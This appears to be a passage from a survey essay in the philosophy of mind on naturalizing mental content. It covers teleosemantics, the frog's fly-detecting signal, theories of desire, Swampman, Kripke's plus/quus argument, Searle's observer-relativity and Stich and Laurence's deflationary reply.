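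One response is to count only some inferences, so that moving from "horse" to "animal" is part of understanding the word, unlike moving from "horse" to "dangerous". This requires a distinction between what is true by virtue of meaning and what people merely believe, and Quine had argued in 1951 that nobody could draw it in a principled way. Fodor agreed with Quine, and Rey (2018), in a memoir of Fodor, lists the rejection of this distinction and of conceptual-role semantics among Fodor's main positions. Harman also accepted Quine's conclusion but kept the theory. He thought two people's thoughts need only be *similar* in content, as their roles usually are. Fodor replied that we would have to say what this similarity consists in. If it means that Kate and Ava share most of their beliefs about horses, then they share some beliefs exactly, which the theory was supposed to rule out.

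A defender could measure similarity by the shape of the two networks of inferences, without assuming that they share any beliefs, but nobody in the 1980s had worked out such a measure. Fodor did not want to depend on one, and he required a theory of content to be atomistic. On an atomistic theory, *Has content been naturalized?* explains, a thinker could have one contentful state without having any others. This requirement is one reason he kept asymmetric dependence. If one law connecting horses with H can give H its content, then Kate and Ava can both think that there is a horse in the lane, whatever else they believe about horses.

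## Theories that ground content in biological function, including the content of desires (1984 to 2017)

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. A heart that stops pumping fails at its function, though it breaks no law of physics, while one that pumps silently has nothing wrong with it. Biology therefore seemed to offer something causal theories of content lacked, a kind of failure that does not depend on anyone's thoughts. From 1984, the philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau used this kind of failure to explain misrepresentation. Their approach, called teleosemantics, derives content from what natural selection or learning favoured a mechanism for doing.

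### What a heart is for

Most of these philosophers accept a selected-effect account of function. On this account, Kate's heart has the function of pumping blood because her ancestors' hearts pumped blood, this helped them survive and reproduce, and that is why she has a heart. Thumping is not its function, because the thumping did not help them. A diseased heart has the same ancestry as a healthy one, so it has the same function even when it cannot perform it. A trait can even have a function that it rarely performs. Papineau (2016) notes in *Teleosemantics* that nearly all sperm die without fertilizing an egg, though that is their function. Traits can also lose their functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of penguins, whose distant ancestors used their forelimbs to fly. Some theorists therefore count only recent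 selection.

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that, roughly, a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a counterexample. A man grips a pole, and an electric current running through him prevents him from letting go. His grip persists because it conducts the current, but conducting electricity is not its function. Requiring a history of selection excludes this case.

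Robert Cummins had suggested in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to the workings of the whole system. This definition doesn't depend on the part's history, but it implies that a heart that cannot pump no longer has the function of pumping, and so cannot be malfunctioning. Some who share Cummins's approach reply that biologists can do without the concept of malfunction, or can define it as what is statistically unusual. Neither reply helps much to explain error, since errors can be common.

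Selection can also happen within an animal's lifetime, through learning. If a pigeon presses a bar more often because pressing has brought it food, learning has selected the behaviour for its result, much as evolution selected hearts for theirs. This matters because few of Kate's beliefs and desires are innate.

Something can have a function without being about anything. Millikan's *Naturalizing intentionality* gives the examples of a stomach, whose purpose is to digest food, and a protective blink, whose purpose is to keep out sand. Both purposes can go unfulfilled, so Brentano was wrong to think that only mental phenomena can be directed at something that does not exist. But a stomach is not about food, so a theory of content must also say which functions make something a representation.

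### Signs, and those who act on them

When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and beavers nearby dive for cover. On Millikan's theory, the first beaver produces a sign and the others consume it, and natural selection has fitted their behaviour together. The slap's meaning depends on how diving in response to slaps helped beavers in the past. Diving wastes energy unless there is danger, so it helped only when there was danger at the time and place of the slap. A slap therefore means that there is danger at that time and place, and it is false if there is none, as when a falling branch startles a beaver into slapping.

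Honeybees have a richer system. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the direction and length of one part of the dance vary with the nectar's direction and distance. The bees that follow the dance find nectar only if a certain rule pairs dances with places. This rule gives content to every possible dance, including those no bee has yet performed.

Producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal, such as a frog's visual system and the mechanism that shoots out its tongue. In Papineau's general account, if a consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the purpose of B is to achieve an end E, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B leads to E. Vervet monkeys in Kenya, for example, look up when they hear a particular alarm call. Looking up helps them survive if an eagle is overhead, so the call means "eagle".

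On this view, the call could have that meaning even if most calls were false alarms. Suppose that looking up reduces a monkey's fitness by 1 unit, and that failing to look up when there is an eagle reduces it by 200. Looking up is worthwhile whenever the chance of an eagle is greater than 1 in 200. Monkeys might therefore benefit from calling at every fast-moving cloud, even if eagles prompted only 2 calls in 100. The call would still mean "eagle", because looking up helps a monkey only when there is an eagle. Millikan and Papineau require only enough successes to explain why the arrangement survived, not the perfect indication that Dretske's earlier theory required. They can also explain why a frog's signal is not about its own retina, since light and retinal patterns do not feed frogs.

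The approach may include too much in a signal's content. A fly would not have benefited a frog without oxygen and gravity. Several of Millikan's interpreters reply that the signal is not about these conditions, because they are present whether or not it occurs. But Karen Neander objected that a diseased fly or a nearby crow would also have spoiled the benefit, so the signal would have to mean something like "uninfected food with no crow near it". Millikan answered that the visual system could have the function of registering this only if something that reached the eye carried information about it, and nothing does. This answer is open to question, because a moving speck is a fairly good sign of food and, where most flies are healthy and crows are rare, of safe food too.

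### Functions that come from learning

In 1986 Dretske examined a simple natural case that seemed to be misrepresentation but was less clear than it first appeared. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down towards mud with little oxygen, where they can live. If we hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. The magnets have misrepresented the world if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but they have represented it correctly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection does not decide between these functions, because the magnets helped the bacteria by indicating where there was little oxygen, and they did this by indicating the direction of the field.

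Dretske responded by requiring that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. If it can always learn another way of detecting the thing, its state cannot represent any fixed list of nearby causes. The drawback is that innate perceptual states then have no definite content.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argues that reward can give a brain state its function. Suppose a state of a young bird's brain tends to occur when flies are nearby. When the bird pecks in response, it gets food, which strengthens the connection between the state and pecking. The state thereby acquires the function of indicating flies. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, explains that Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause. Activity in the bird's brain triggers each peck, but the brain came to be structured so that this activity leads to pecking because the state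 indicated flies while the bird was learning. Dretske wanted content to help explain behavior, unlike the meaning of a soprano's words, which plays no part when her singing shatters a glass. His account gives content this role because what the state indicated is part of the reason why the bird pecks.

Buckner objected, however, that Dretske's theory could not give states definite contents and also allow for error. If the state indicated flies perfectly during learning, it would mean "fly", but, as Cummins had also noted, learning is rarely perfect. If a looser connection is enough, the bird can make mistakes while learning, but the state is then connected to some degree with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark specks. These are all connected to some degree with the reward too, so the reward alone does not single out one of them.

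Neander's theory, which she set out most fully in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), is closer to Dretske's than to Millikan's. She asks what a sensory system has the function of *responding to*. If selection favoured a visual system because red things caused it to go into a certain state, then that state represents red. Selection also favoured the system for responding to light from red things, but only as a means of responding to the things themselves. Like Fodor, Neander uses an asymmetry to exclude unwanted causes, but hers lies in the history of selection, while his concerns what would happen if horses stopped causing thoughts of horses. She offers the theory only for perception. It could not cover all thoughts because, as Millikan pointed out, tomorrow does not cause thoughts about tomorrow.

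### What the frog's signal means

Philosophers have compared these theories mainly by asking what happens in a frog that snaps at a fly. The facts come largely from *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959). A frog will starve to death surrounded by food that does not move, but it will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, including a bit of dangled meat. The experimenters placed a frog in front of an aluminium hemisphere, used magnets to move objects around its inner surface, and recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve.

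Lettvin and colleagues found four main kinds of fibre. One kind responds to sharp edges, one to moving edges and one to dimming. The fourth responds to small dark objects with curved outlines. A fibre of this kind did not respond when they waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. They were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

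Philosophers usually shorten this description to "small, dark, moving thing", though the fibre can keep responding after the object stops. The experimenters kept their frogs still, so the recordings show what excites a fibre but not how the brain uses the fibre's signal to aim the tongue.

Fodor argued in 1990 that natural selection does not determine what the frog's signal means. Suppose that all the small, dark, moving specks near a frog are flies. Whenever the frog snaps at a speck, it also snaps at a fly, so we could equally say that selection favoured it for catching flies or for catching specks. Defenders of teleosemantics can reply by appealing to causes. Catching flies kept frogs alive because flies are nutritious, not because they are dark. Fodor later turned his argument into an attack on the theory of natural selection itself, to which Alex Rosenberg replied.

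A frog that catches a fly also swallows it, digests it and survives, and any of these benefits might determine what the frog's signal means. Papineau chooses among them by asking what each part's specific job is. If oxygen fails to circulate, the lungs may be at fault and not the heart, so the heart's specific job is only to pump. If a frog catches a fly but cannot swallow it, the prey-catching system has still done its job, so the signal that guides this system means that there is a flying insect in a certain direction. In an earlier paper, *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau held that such simple states have different contents relative to different biological systems.

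Here is how the theories would judge two things that a frog might snap at, taking the stated contents literally:

| Theory | What the signal means | Dangled meat | Speck of dirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | frog food | correct | error |
| Papineau (2016) | flying insect | error | error |
| Neander | small, dark, moving thing | correct | correct |
| Dretske (1986) | nothing definite, if the response is innate | neither | neither |

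Neander's answer allows for error, although it may not seem to. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. On her theory, the frog is misrepresenting them as small, dark and moving.

All these philosophers expect a healthy frog to snap at the dirt, so more experiments on what frogs snap at would not settle the matter. Evidence about what else the signal does could be more useful, as Paul Pietroski's example of the kimu shows. These imaginary creatures acquire a mutation that makes them approach red things. Each dawn they climb a hill towards the red sunrise and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. On Millikan's theory their inner state means "no snorf here", even though they would walk into a crowd of snorf that held a red flag. Pietroski thought it obvious that the state means "red". Papineau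 replies that this is obvious only if we imagine that the kimu also use their sight to find apples or avoid blood, in which case Papineau's theory could also count the state as meaning "red". If the state only keeps them away from snorf, "no snorf here" is not so strange.

Frogs seem to be like these simpler kimu. Papineau cites work showing that brain damage can affect a frog's ability to catch prey independently of its abilities to avoid obstacles and to jump away from looming threats, which suggests that each ability has its own channel of information. So we cannot expect to learn much about the signal's content from its other uses.

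The remaining evidence comes from scientific explanations. Neander argues that theories of vision explain how an animal first registers an object's visible features and only then anything deeper, such as whether it is food. This favours her description for explaining how the frog sees, while Millikan's is more useful for explaining why snapping keeps frogs alive. Neither side is mistaken about the frog. The philosopher Karl Bergman accepts that the content of the frog's signal is indeterminate but sees good reason to think that human beliefs are different. Indeterminacy seems reasonable for frogs, though it makes them a poor test of a theory of what people think.

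### What a desire is for

Causal theories explain little about desires. Papineau's chapter *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, which gives the 1993 version of his theory, explains desires first and then beliefs. A desire is for the effect that selection favoured it for producing. Kate's thirst makes her drink, which gets water into her body and may also wet her shirt, but only the first effect explains why people have this desire. The water then helps her survive, but her thirst has done its specific job even if her stomach fails to absorb it.

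This fits the fact that people do not simply aim to leave descendants. Papineau observes that they keep eating chocolate even when they know it will only make them fat. He suggests that working out how best to spread one's genes would overtax anyone's brain, so we evolved short-term goals that usually serve that end.

For beliefs, Papineau borrows an idea from the British philosopher Frank Ramsey (1927), which Jamie Whyte developed into success semantics in 1990. On this view, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires behind them. Suppose Kate wants food, and a certain belief makes her go to the fridge. Going there will get her food if the fridge contains some, so her belief is that there is food in the fridge.

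Kate also has beliefs about where the fridge is, so Papineau proposes to work out the contents of all her beliefs together, like the unknowns in a set of simultaneous equations. A belief's truth condition must guarantee success whenever anyone acts on a belief of that type, so a lucky success does not make a belief true. Circumstances about which Kate has no beliefs are harder to deal with. If gravity failed on her way to the kitchen, all her beliefs about food and fridges could be true and she would still go hungry. Bence Nanay argued in 2013 that success semantics in its present form faces decisive objections, and proposed to keep it only for the simple mental states that immediately precede an action.

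Success semantics explains truth by satisfaction, so it would also be circular if it defined a desire as being for whatever results from acting on it when one's beliefs are true. Papineau compares this to solving one equation with two unknowns. If Kate's belief about the train to Paris is true, she gets what she wants, but this would hold just as well if her belief and her desire were both about Lyon, so something else must determine what she wants.

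Papineau uses biological function to explain what a desire is for, while others looked to the person's present psychology. Bertrand Russell in 1921 and Whyte in 1991 suggested that a desire is satisfied by whatever makes it go away, as food does with hunger. But eating salted peanuts can make someone want more of them, and someone who fails to get a thing may stop wanting it. Dretske appealed to reward instead, proposing that a desire is for the result that makes us more likely to repeat the behaviour that led to it. Papineau objects that he has often satisfied his desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop without coming to want to visit the shop for its own sake. This objection seems to miss part of Dretske's idea, since someone could become more likely to go to the shop without wanting the visit for itself. But Papineau is right that people who can reason about means do not need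 reward to strengthen every action that works.

Whyte combined the two ideas. He used the disappearance of desires and the strengthening of behaviour to fix the contents of some basic desires, then used these to fix the contents of beliefs, and the beliefs to fix the contents of the remaining desires. Jake Chandler objected that the second step, from basic desires to beliefs, cannot be completed. Kate's belief about the train might serve her hunger, if there is lunch on board, but also her wish to see the Louvre. Its truth has to guarantee success for *every* desire it might serve, so we need to know the contents of all these desires before we can say what she believes.

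Biological functions could in principle fix the contents of all desires at once, but many desires have no history of selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is John, who wants to bury his broken iPhone under a magnolia tree. The desire for sunny weather is also a problem, because it cannot bring that weather about. Papineau could answer that desires have parts, and that once simpler beliefs and desires have given the concepts of burying, telephones and trees their contents, John can combine these concepts in new ways. Nobody has worked out this answer in detail, and it requires basic desires to have definite contents already.

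### A rat at a lever

Suppose a hungry rat has learned to press a lever that delivers sweet pellets. It presses the lever, eats a pellet, tastes sweetness and absorbs calories, and it might want any of these.

Papineau distinguishes two ways an animal could benefit from the fact that one thing leads to another. It could come to want the means for its own sake, or it could want the result and believe that the means will produce it. To test whether a rat that presses a lever for food pellets wants to press for its own sake, an experimenter could feed it some of the pellets away from the lever and then make it ill, so that it comes to avoid them. The rat then returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing, so it cannot learn anything new from the results of pressing. If it presses much less than before, and less than rats that became ill at some unrelated time, it was pressing for the pellets.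 If it presses as much as ever, it may want to press, or it may just have a habit.

A second test would require more and more presses for each pellet. David Premack's *Reward and Punishment versus Freedom* describes a similar procedure with rats that must run in order to eat. If an experimenter gradually requires more running for less eating, a rat can end up running "almost endlessly". The test would measure how much the rat will do to go on eating, but not what it wants from the food.

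To separate taste from calories, we could offer the rat pellets sweetened with saccharin, which has almost no calories. On other days, pressing the lever could send sugar solution through a tube into the rat's stomach, giving it calories without the taste. If the rat keeps working for saccharin but not for the tube, taste keeps it pressing, and if it does the reverse, calories do. If it works equally well for a sweet liquid, it does not care about pellets as such. But if it works for both saccharin and the tube, it has either two desires or one desire for taste-or-calories, which is the disjunction problem again.

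Even a clear result would not settle what the rat wants. Suppose that it keeps pressing for saccharin and never has enough, but stops after twenty sugar pellets. By the standard of reward, it wants a sweet taste, which saccharin provides. By the standard of what makes the desire go away, it wants calories, and saccharin doesn't supply them. Papineau's theory seems to favour a third answer, that the rat wants to eat sugar. Evolution presumably favoured a liking for sweetness because it got sugar into animals' bodies, and absorbing the calories is the gut's job. But the rat's ancestors tasted sweetness nearly every time they ate sugar, and one could argue that producing the taste was the desire's more immediate job. The tests can show that the rat is not pressing for the sake of pressing, and which results keep it at the lever, but we would need to know which theory of desire is right to tell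 whether it is getting what it wants.

### Swampman

In 1987 Davidson imagined particles colliding by accident in a swamp and forming an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman talks to Davidson's friends, who notice nothing odd. But he has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on a selected-effect account his parts have no functions and he at first has no beliefs or desires. Many people find this conclusion hard to believe. Davidson raised the case against his own view, which also makes content depend on history, but it has become a standard objection to teleosemantics.

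Millikan and Neander accept the surprising result. They compare beliefs with water, whose nature people also had to discover. Beliefs might turn out to require a certain history, whatever we are inclined to say about Swampman. We can be misled about him because in real life nothing so intricately organized arises by chance. This reply is harder to accept if Swampman is conscious. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that is a state with content. Dretske would deny that he is conscious, while Neander and Papineau would allow that he might be conscious without having any such content.

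Papineau goes further in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, claiming that the Swampman case is "not even the start of an objection". He takes teleosemantics to be about what beliefs are in the actual world, which contains no Swampman. The theory could still be true of us even if a merely possible creature had beliefs without a history. Peter Schulte objects that a theory that allows this no longer reduces content to selection. His objection has force if teleosemantics is meant as a discovered identity, which would have to hold for both possible and actual creatures.

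Swampman also poses a problem for the view that content explains behaviour. He moves exactly as Davidson would, so if he has no beliefs, beliefs cannot be needed to make his arm go up. Dretske's distinction provides an answer, because past learning explains why a certain brain state is connected to a certain movement in Davidson, whereas in Swampman the connection is an accident. Content would then explain how Davidson came to be organized as he is, and his present brain states would produce the movement. Some philosophers instead drop the appeal to history. Nanay, for instance, holds that a trait's function is, roughly, what would contribute to the creature's fitness, so Swampman's states could have functions from the start. Critics have attacked this account heavily.

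### Accuracy and practical success

The American philosopher Tyler Burge objected in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that natural selection favours whatever is useful, which is not the same as what is accurate, since a false belief can save a life and a true one can end it. If so, no biological function could be the function of representing accurately.

Papineau replies by distinguishing several cases in which truth and success do not coincide. The monkeys' false alarms are common, but they bring no benefit, so they are no part of the call's function. Nor do lucky successes count. If a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way, it gets water, but its belief has not performed its function of fitting the monkey's behaviour to where the water is. Similarly, if an insect's camouflage delights a child whose laughter scares off a bird, the insect benefits,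 but not because the camouflage has performed its function of hiding it.

Some beliefs, however, may help *because* they are false. Suppose natural selection disposes people to believe before a battle that they will not be hurt, so that they do not flinch. Papineau answers that this belief has a special function, which is to make people fight, and a function it shares with all other beliefs, which is to guide people to what they want. He imagines Cuthbert Coward, who would far rather stay unhurt than win. If the belief is false and leads Cuthbert into battle, it serves its special function, but he gets hurt and so does not get what he wants. On Papineau's view, only the shared function determines what the belief means, and the belief must be true to serve it.

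Papineau treats this function as basic because it is what beliefs in general do. He can offer this independent reason to a critic who might suspect that he picked the function because it happens to be associated with truth. The reply is less convincing for a creature without desires, like the frog, because there is no such general function to appeal to.

Burge also complained that teleosemantics finds representations almost everywhere, including in plants and bacteria, where they explain nothing that chemistry and simple reactions do not. Millikan's theory arguably applies to all living things, and some of its defenders accept this. Others add a condition. Schulte proposes that sensory states represent only if the system that produces them can register a feature as constant while its effects on the senses change, as when we see that a man walking away stays the same size although his image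 on the retina shrinks. Burge himself treats such abilities as the mark of perception. *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness* concedes that calling a primitive organism's reactions "representation" blurs the line between psychology and the rest of biology, but does not regard this as an insurmountable obstacle to Dretske's programme, at least for genuine perception. In *Burge on representation and biological function*, Vicente examines three of Burge's arguments against reducing representational function to biological function and finds none convincing.

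## Arguments that the project cannot succeed or does not matter (1980 to 2000)

While Burge attacked one family of theories, other critics doubted the whole project. Saul Kripke, an American logician, set out the most discussed of their arguments in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). It concludes that no fact about a person settles what she means by a word, even "plus". If that is right, there is no condition C to find. Kripke drew the argument from Wittgenstein's later writings, and *Kripke against Kripkenstein* quotes Kripke's warning that he was not trying to speak for himself.

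### Plus and quus

Suppose that Kate has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 plus 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that if she wants to go on using "plus" as she always has, she should answer 5. By "plus", he says, she has always meant a different operation, quus:

*x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;*
*x quus y = 5 otherwise.*

Every sum Kate has done fits both operations, since 20 plus 30 and 20 quus 30 are both 50. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, the sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. He doubts only that Kate used to mean addition by "plus". He also grants that she can remember everything she has ever done or thought. He admits that his suggestion is wild, but asks what fact about Kate makes it false. If no fact settled what she meant in the past, what she means now is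 unsettled too.

The same problem arises if Kate replies that she learned a method rather than a list of answers. To add two numbers, she counts out a heap of marbles for each, pushes the heaps together and counts the result. But she has used "count" only on small heaps, so she may have meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 whenever one of the two original heaps had 57 marbles or more. A mental picture doesn't help either, because an imagined patch of green could equally be a sample of "grue", the colour of things that are green until some future date and blue after it. Any instruction Kate gives herself can be taken in more than one way, and so can any further instruction about how to take it.

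Addition is simpler than quaddition, but Kripke argued that this doesn't answer the sceptic, because simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses about some fact, whereas the sceptic is asking what the fact is. Kate also knows what she means without having to find the simplest account of her past answers.

Lewis replied by making simplicity part of what fixes meaning. In 1983 he added a constraint to the six he had placed on interpretations of Karl. Some properties, such as having a certain electric charge, are more natural than others, and the best interpretation assigns the more natural contents. He wrote that quadding is "worse by a disjunction". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Boghossian objects that he sees no notion of naturalness that would cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. That is a fair complaint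 about charge and addition, but it is hard to believe that adding and quadding are equally natural.

### What Kate would say

Most physicalists would answer the sceptic by appealing to Kate's dispositions. They would say she meant plus, not quus, because if anyone had asked her yesterday for 68 plus 57, she would have said 125. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that causal theories and conceptual-role theories both appeal to dispositions in this way, so the sceptic's reply threatens both Fodor's causal theory and Harman's conceptual-role theory.

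He answers that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that Kate would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic therefore defines "skaddition", which agrees with addition for every pair of numbers she could add in her lifetime and gives 5 for the rest. Everything she would ever say fits both. She might protest that adding 1 to a number *always* gives a larger number, which is untrue of skaddition. But the sceptic can take her "always" to cover only numbers small enough for her to add, much as Quine's second linguist reinterpreted "is the same as".

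Simon Blackburn, a British philosopher, replied that ordinary dispositions are unlimited in the same way. A glass is disposed to break if someone strikes it near the star Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, Kate's answer for huge numbers is the one she would reach by repeating the procedures she already uses. Boghossian objected that the glass would not have to be any different from how it is now to break near Alpha Centauri, but Kate would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. With such a brain she might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't show that she has the ability to beat him now.

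Blackburn's suggestion is better than this makes it sound, because adding long numbers only involves repeating small steps. Kate adds two digits, writes down the last digit of the sum, carries if she has to, and moves left. She can do each step with the brain she has. But she is also disposed to get tired, lose her place and stop, so a dispositionalist has to say that carrying is part of what she means by "plus" and that stopping is not.

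That leads to the problem of error. Smith always forgets to carry, so he says that 19 plus 19 is 28. If his dispositions to answer determine what he means, he has correctly performed an operation other than addition. Kate's cow on a dark night raised the same difficulty. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that only a person's dispositions in normal situations count, when she is clear-headed and nothing interferes with her thinking. She means addition if she is almost certain to give the sum in those situations. According to an objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a clear-headed person might mean some other operation and get it wrong every time, and Warren can exclude this only by building what she means into the description of a normal situation. Warren would presumably deny that such a person is possible. Smith is a harder case for him, because Smith may be sober and rested and still forget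 to carry.

### Whether meaning tells us what we ought to say

Kripke thought all these difficulties came from a deeper one. If Kate means addition, she *should* say 125, but a description of her dispositions covers only what she *would* say.

Explaining what makes an answer right is a separate problem from the shortage of evidence. Imagine an immortal Kate who could add numbers of any size and never made a mistake. Her dispositions would fit addition and no other operation, but one could still ask why the answer she would give is the right one. Conversely, a book that told her what she ought to answer for every pair of numbers below 57 would not distinguish plus from quus.

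The seriousness of the second problem depends on how much the "should" involves. Nearly everyone agrees that if "green" means green, it is true of green things and false of everything else. A theory that assigns the word to the right things already accounts for this. Some philosophers, including Daniel Whiting, hold that meaning also creates obligations or permissions to use words in certain ways. Others, including Anandi Hattiangadi and Åsa Wikforss, deny this. Lying seems to support the critics. A man who tells the police that his red car is green, in order to mislead them, is using "green" with its usual meaning. He may be doing wrong, but only by deceiving them. If the critics are right, a naturalist has to explain how answers can be incorrect but does not have to explain obligation in natural terms.

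### Hoverflies

Teleosemantics offers a standard that behaviour can fail to meet. *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Millikan 1990) begins with the male hoverfly, which sets off to intercept a passing female rather than flying straight at her. Biologists found that he follows a rule. He turns by the angle between her image and the centre of his retina, minus a tenth of the image's speed in degrees per second, plus or minus 180 degrees. If the image is at 60 degrees and moving at 100 degrees per second, the rule gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, a turn of 130 degrees to the other side.

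Suppose that no female's image has ever moved clockwise across a male's retina at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Every successful chase then also fits the "quoverfly" rule, which is to follow the hoverfly rule except at those speeds, and at those speeds to stay put. Millikan denies that this is the hoverfly's rule, because the exception does nothing to explain how his ancestors caught females. Similarly, the color of a red, fur-lined coat does nothing to explain why it keeps its wearer warm. The hoverfly's rule would be the same even if all hoverflies had a blind spot at those speeds, so that their dispositions fitted the quoverfly rule exactly. Staying put never helped an ancestor, so a male who does it is failing to do what his turning mechanism is for.

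People do not inherit a rule for "plus", so Millikan needs purposes that come from learning. A rat that falls ill after eating something avoids that taste from then on. If it has just eaten soap, it acquires the biological purpose of avoiding what tastes like soap, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before. In the same way, she argues, an evolved capacity to form concepts and lessons in arithmetic together give Kate the purpose of adding, which covers sums that nobody has done. Millikan leaves it to psychologists to explain how this happens.

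This account handles Smith's case well, because he can have a purpose and regularly fail to achieve it. It also gives "should" a meaning that doesn't involve obligations. Quus is harder to exclude. Millikan acknowledges that she assumes an objective difference between natural properties and cobbled-together ones like grue, so she relies on something close to Lewis's constraint. The assumption is easy to accept for hoverflies, because the geometry of interception is the same at every speed. But the sums that helped anyone's ancestors, or earned a child praise at school, all involved small numbers. To exclude skaddition, the explanation of why learning arithmetic was useful has to refer to addition in general, and Millikan doesn't show that it must.

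### Living without the fact

On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein accepts that there is no fact about what Jones means by "plus" and explains why we may talk of meaning anyway. We can say that Jones means addition as long as his answers agree with other people's often enough. This practice is useful, for example when a shopkeeper has to decide whom to trust with change. Boghossian and others have objected that this account relies on the kind of fact it denies. If there is a rule for when we may say that Jones means addition, the sceptic can ask what makes that our rule rather than some quus-like variant. The same objection applies to any irrealist who wants to keep talk of content because it is useful and still distinguish correct from incorrect uses of it.

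### Searle's observer

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. Chinese questions come in, and he matches shapes to send out answers that would satisfy a native speaker. He is carrying out a program without understanding the questions or his answers. Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* concludes that a program alone cannot make a mind, because programs are purely formal and minds have contents. Fodor could accept this, which is why he wanted a separate theory linking symbols to what they represent, such as horses.

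Searle later argued, more radically, that physics describes the voltages in a chip, but those voltages are 0s and 1s only because somebody treats them that way. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity (1996)* points out that this claim concerns whether a machine has symbols at all, which is a question prior to what the symbols mean. Searle added that, on the usual definitions of computation, the wall behind him was running a word-processing program, since some pattern among its many moving molecules was bound to match the program's structure.

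A good reply to the example of the wall is that a computer running the program would have responded differently if someone had pressed another key, and the wall would not. But Preston distinguishes the wall argument from one that Searle considered more fundamental. If symbols exist only for an observer, so does computation, and computation therefore cannot be what gives the observer's own thoughts their content.

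Searle is right that physics has no definition of "symbol", but this does not show that symbols depend on an observer. Physics has no definition of "kidney" either, and kidneys do not depend on who is looking. An engineer chooses which voltage to call 1, but not how the chip's later states depend on its earlier ones. The choice can still affect what the chip counts as computing. A component whose output is high only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high is 1, and "or" if high is 0. The physical pattern narrows the possibilities to two, and something else has to determine which is correct. That could be an observer, but it could also be a causal or biological relation of the kind that naturalists were looking for.

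Searle made a similar argument about functions in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), where he remarked that if we valued thumping noises above everything, the function of the heart would be to thump. If functions depend on what people value, teleosemantics explains content in terms of valuing, which itself has content. Its defenders reply that hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, whatever anyone values. Searle can answer that this history contains only more causes and nothing that amounts to failure. But the theory needs only the distinction between effects that explain why hearts exist and effects that don't, and that distinction does not depend on an observer. Searle was not a dualist. He held that brains produce content through a biological process, and he tied content to consciousness, but he did not explain how brains produce it.

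### Would failure matter?

Suppose the critics are right and nobody can naturalize content. Stich and Laurence asked in 1994 why that should worry anyone. They argued that a sense of "naturalizing" worth worrying about has to meet two constraints:

1. If content cannot be naturalized in this sense, something terrible follows. Either nobody has beliefs, or beliefs cause nothing, or there are no psychological laws.
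2. There is some reason to think that content cannot be naturalized in this sense.

They went through the candidates and found none that met both.

If naturalizing intentionality means defining it, the project will probably fail, but the failure would be harmless. Nobody can define "pig" either, and pigs still exist. Things that can't be defined can also have effects and obey laws. John Wilkes Booth's shot caused Lincoln's death even if "shot" and "death" have no definitions, and forces obey the laws of physics even if "force" has none.

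If naturalizing intentionality means finding its essential property, as chemists did for water, failure is again harmless. Science will not discover a hidden essence of couches, wars or famines, but these things still exist. Stich and Laurence doubted that this reading met the second constraint either. The theory of reference behind it allows people to be badly wrong about what their words refer to. So even if people commonly attribute to beliefs features that science can't accept, the word "belief" may refer to states without those features.

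That leaves *supervenience*, and the result depends on which facts content must supervene on. Stich and Laurence mainly used a weak version, which compares two things in the same possible world.

Most philosophers who accept Putnam's story about Twin Earth agree that some mental content does not supervene on the present physical state of a person's insides. George Bush had beliefs about Mikhail Gorbachev, while Bush's exact double on a distant planet had beliefs about Gorbachev's double. But it doesn't follow that such content is unreal. Being a real $100 bill does not supervene on the bill's insides either, since an atom-for-atom copy is still a forgery, yet real bills exist. Nor does it follow that content can't be a cause or figure in laws. If a Picasso sculpture falls on a man and crushes him, being crushed by a Picasso caused his death, though a perfect copy would have killed him just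 as well. Under Gresham's law, bad money can drive out good, although nothing inside a coin makes it money.

The second possible base is wider and includes all of a person's physical properties, which Stich and Laurence understood as those that might appear in laws of physics. Having met Gorbachev and not his double is probably not one of them, so content fails to supervene on this base too. This failure is as harmless as before, because being a genuine Picasso doesn't supervene on a painting's physical properties either.

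Finally, one could include every property that is neither intentional nor semantic. This option fails the second constraint. Two things in the same world that shared all such properties would share their location at every moment and their entire history, so they would be one thing, which cannot differ from itself. Supervenience in this sense therefore cannot fail, although it would be a disaster if it did.

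Stich and Laurence also imagined a world that matches ours in every non-intentional respect and in which Dan Quayle, then a recent vice-president, is a mindless robot. Such a world seems logically possible, but they did not find this alarming, because it would not stop the actual Quayle from having thoughts.

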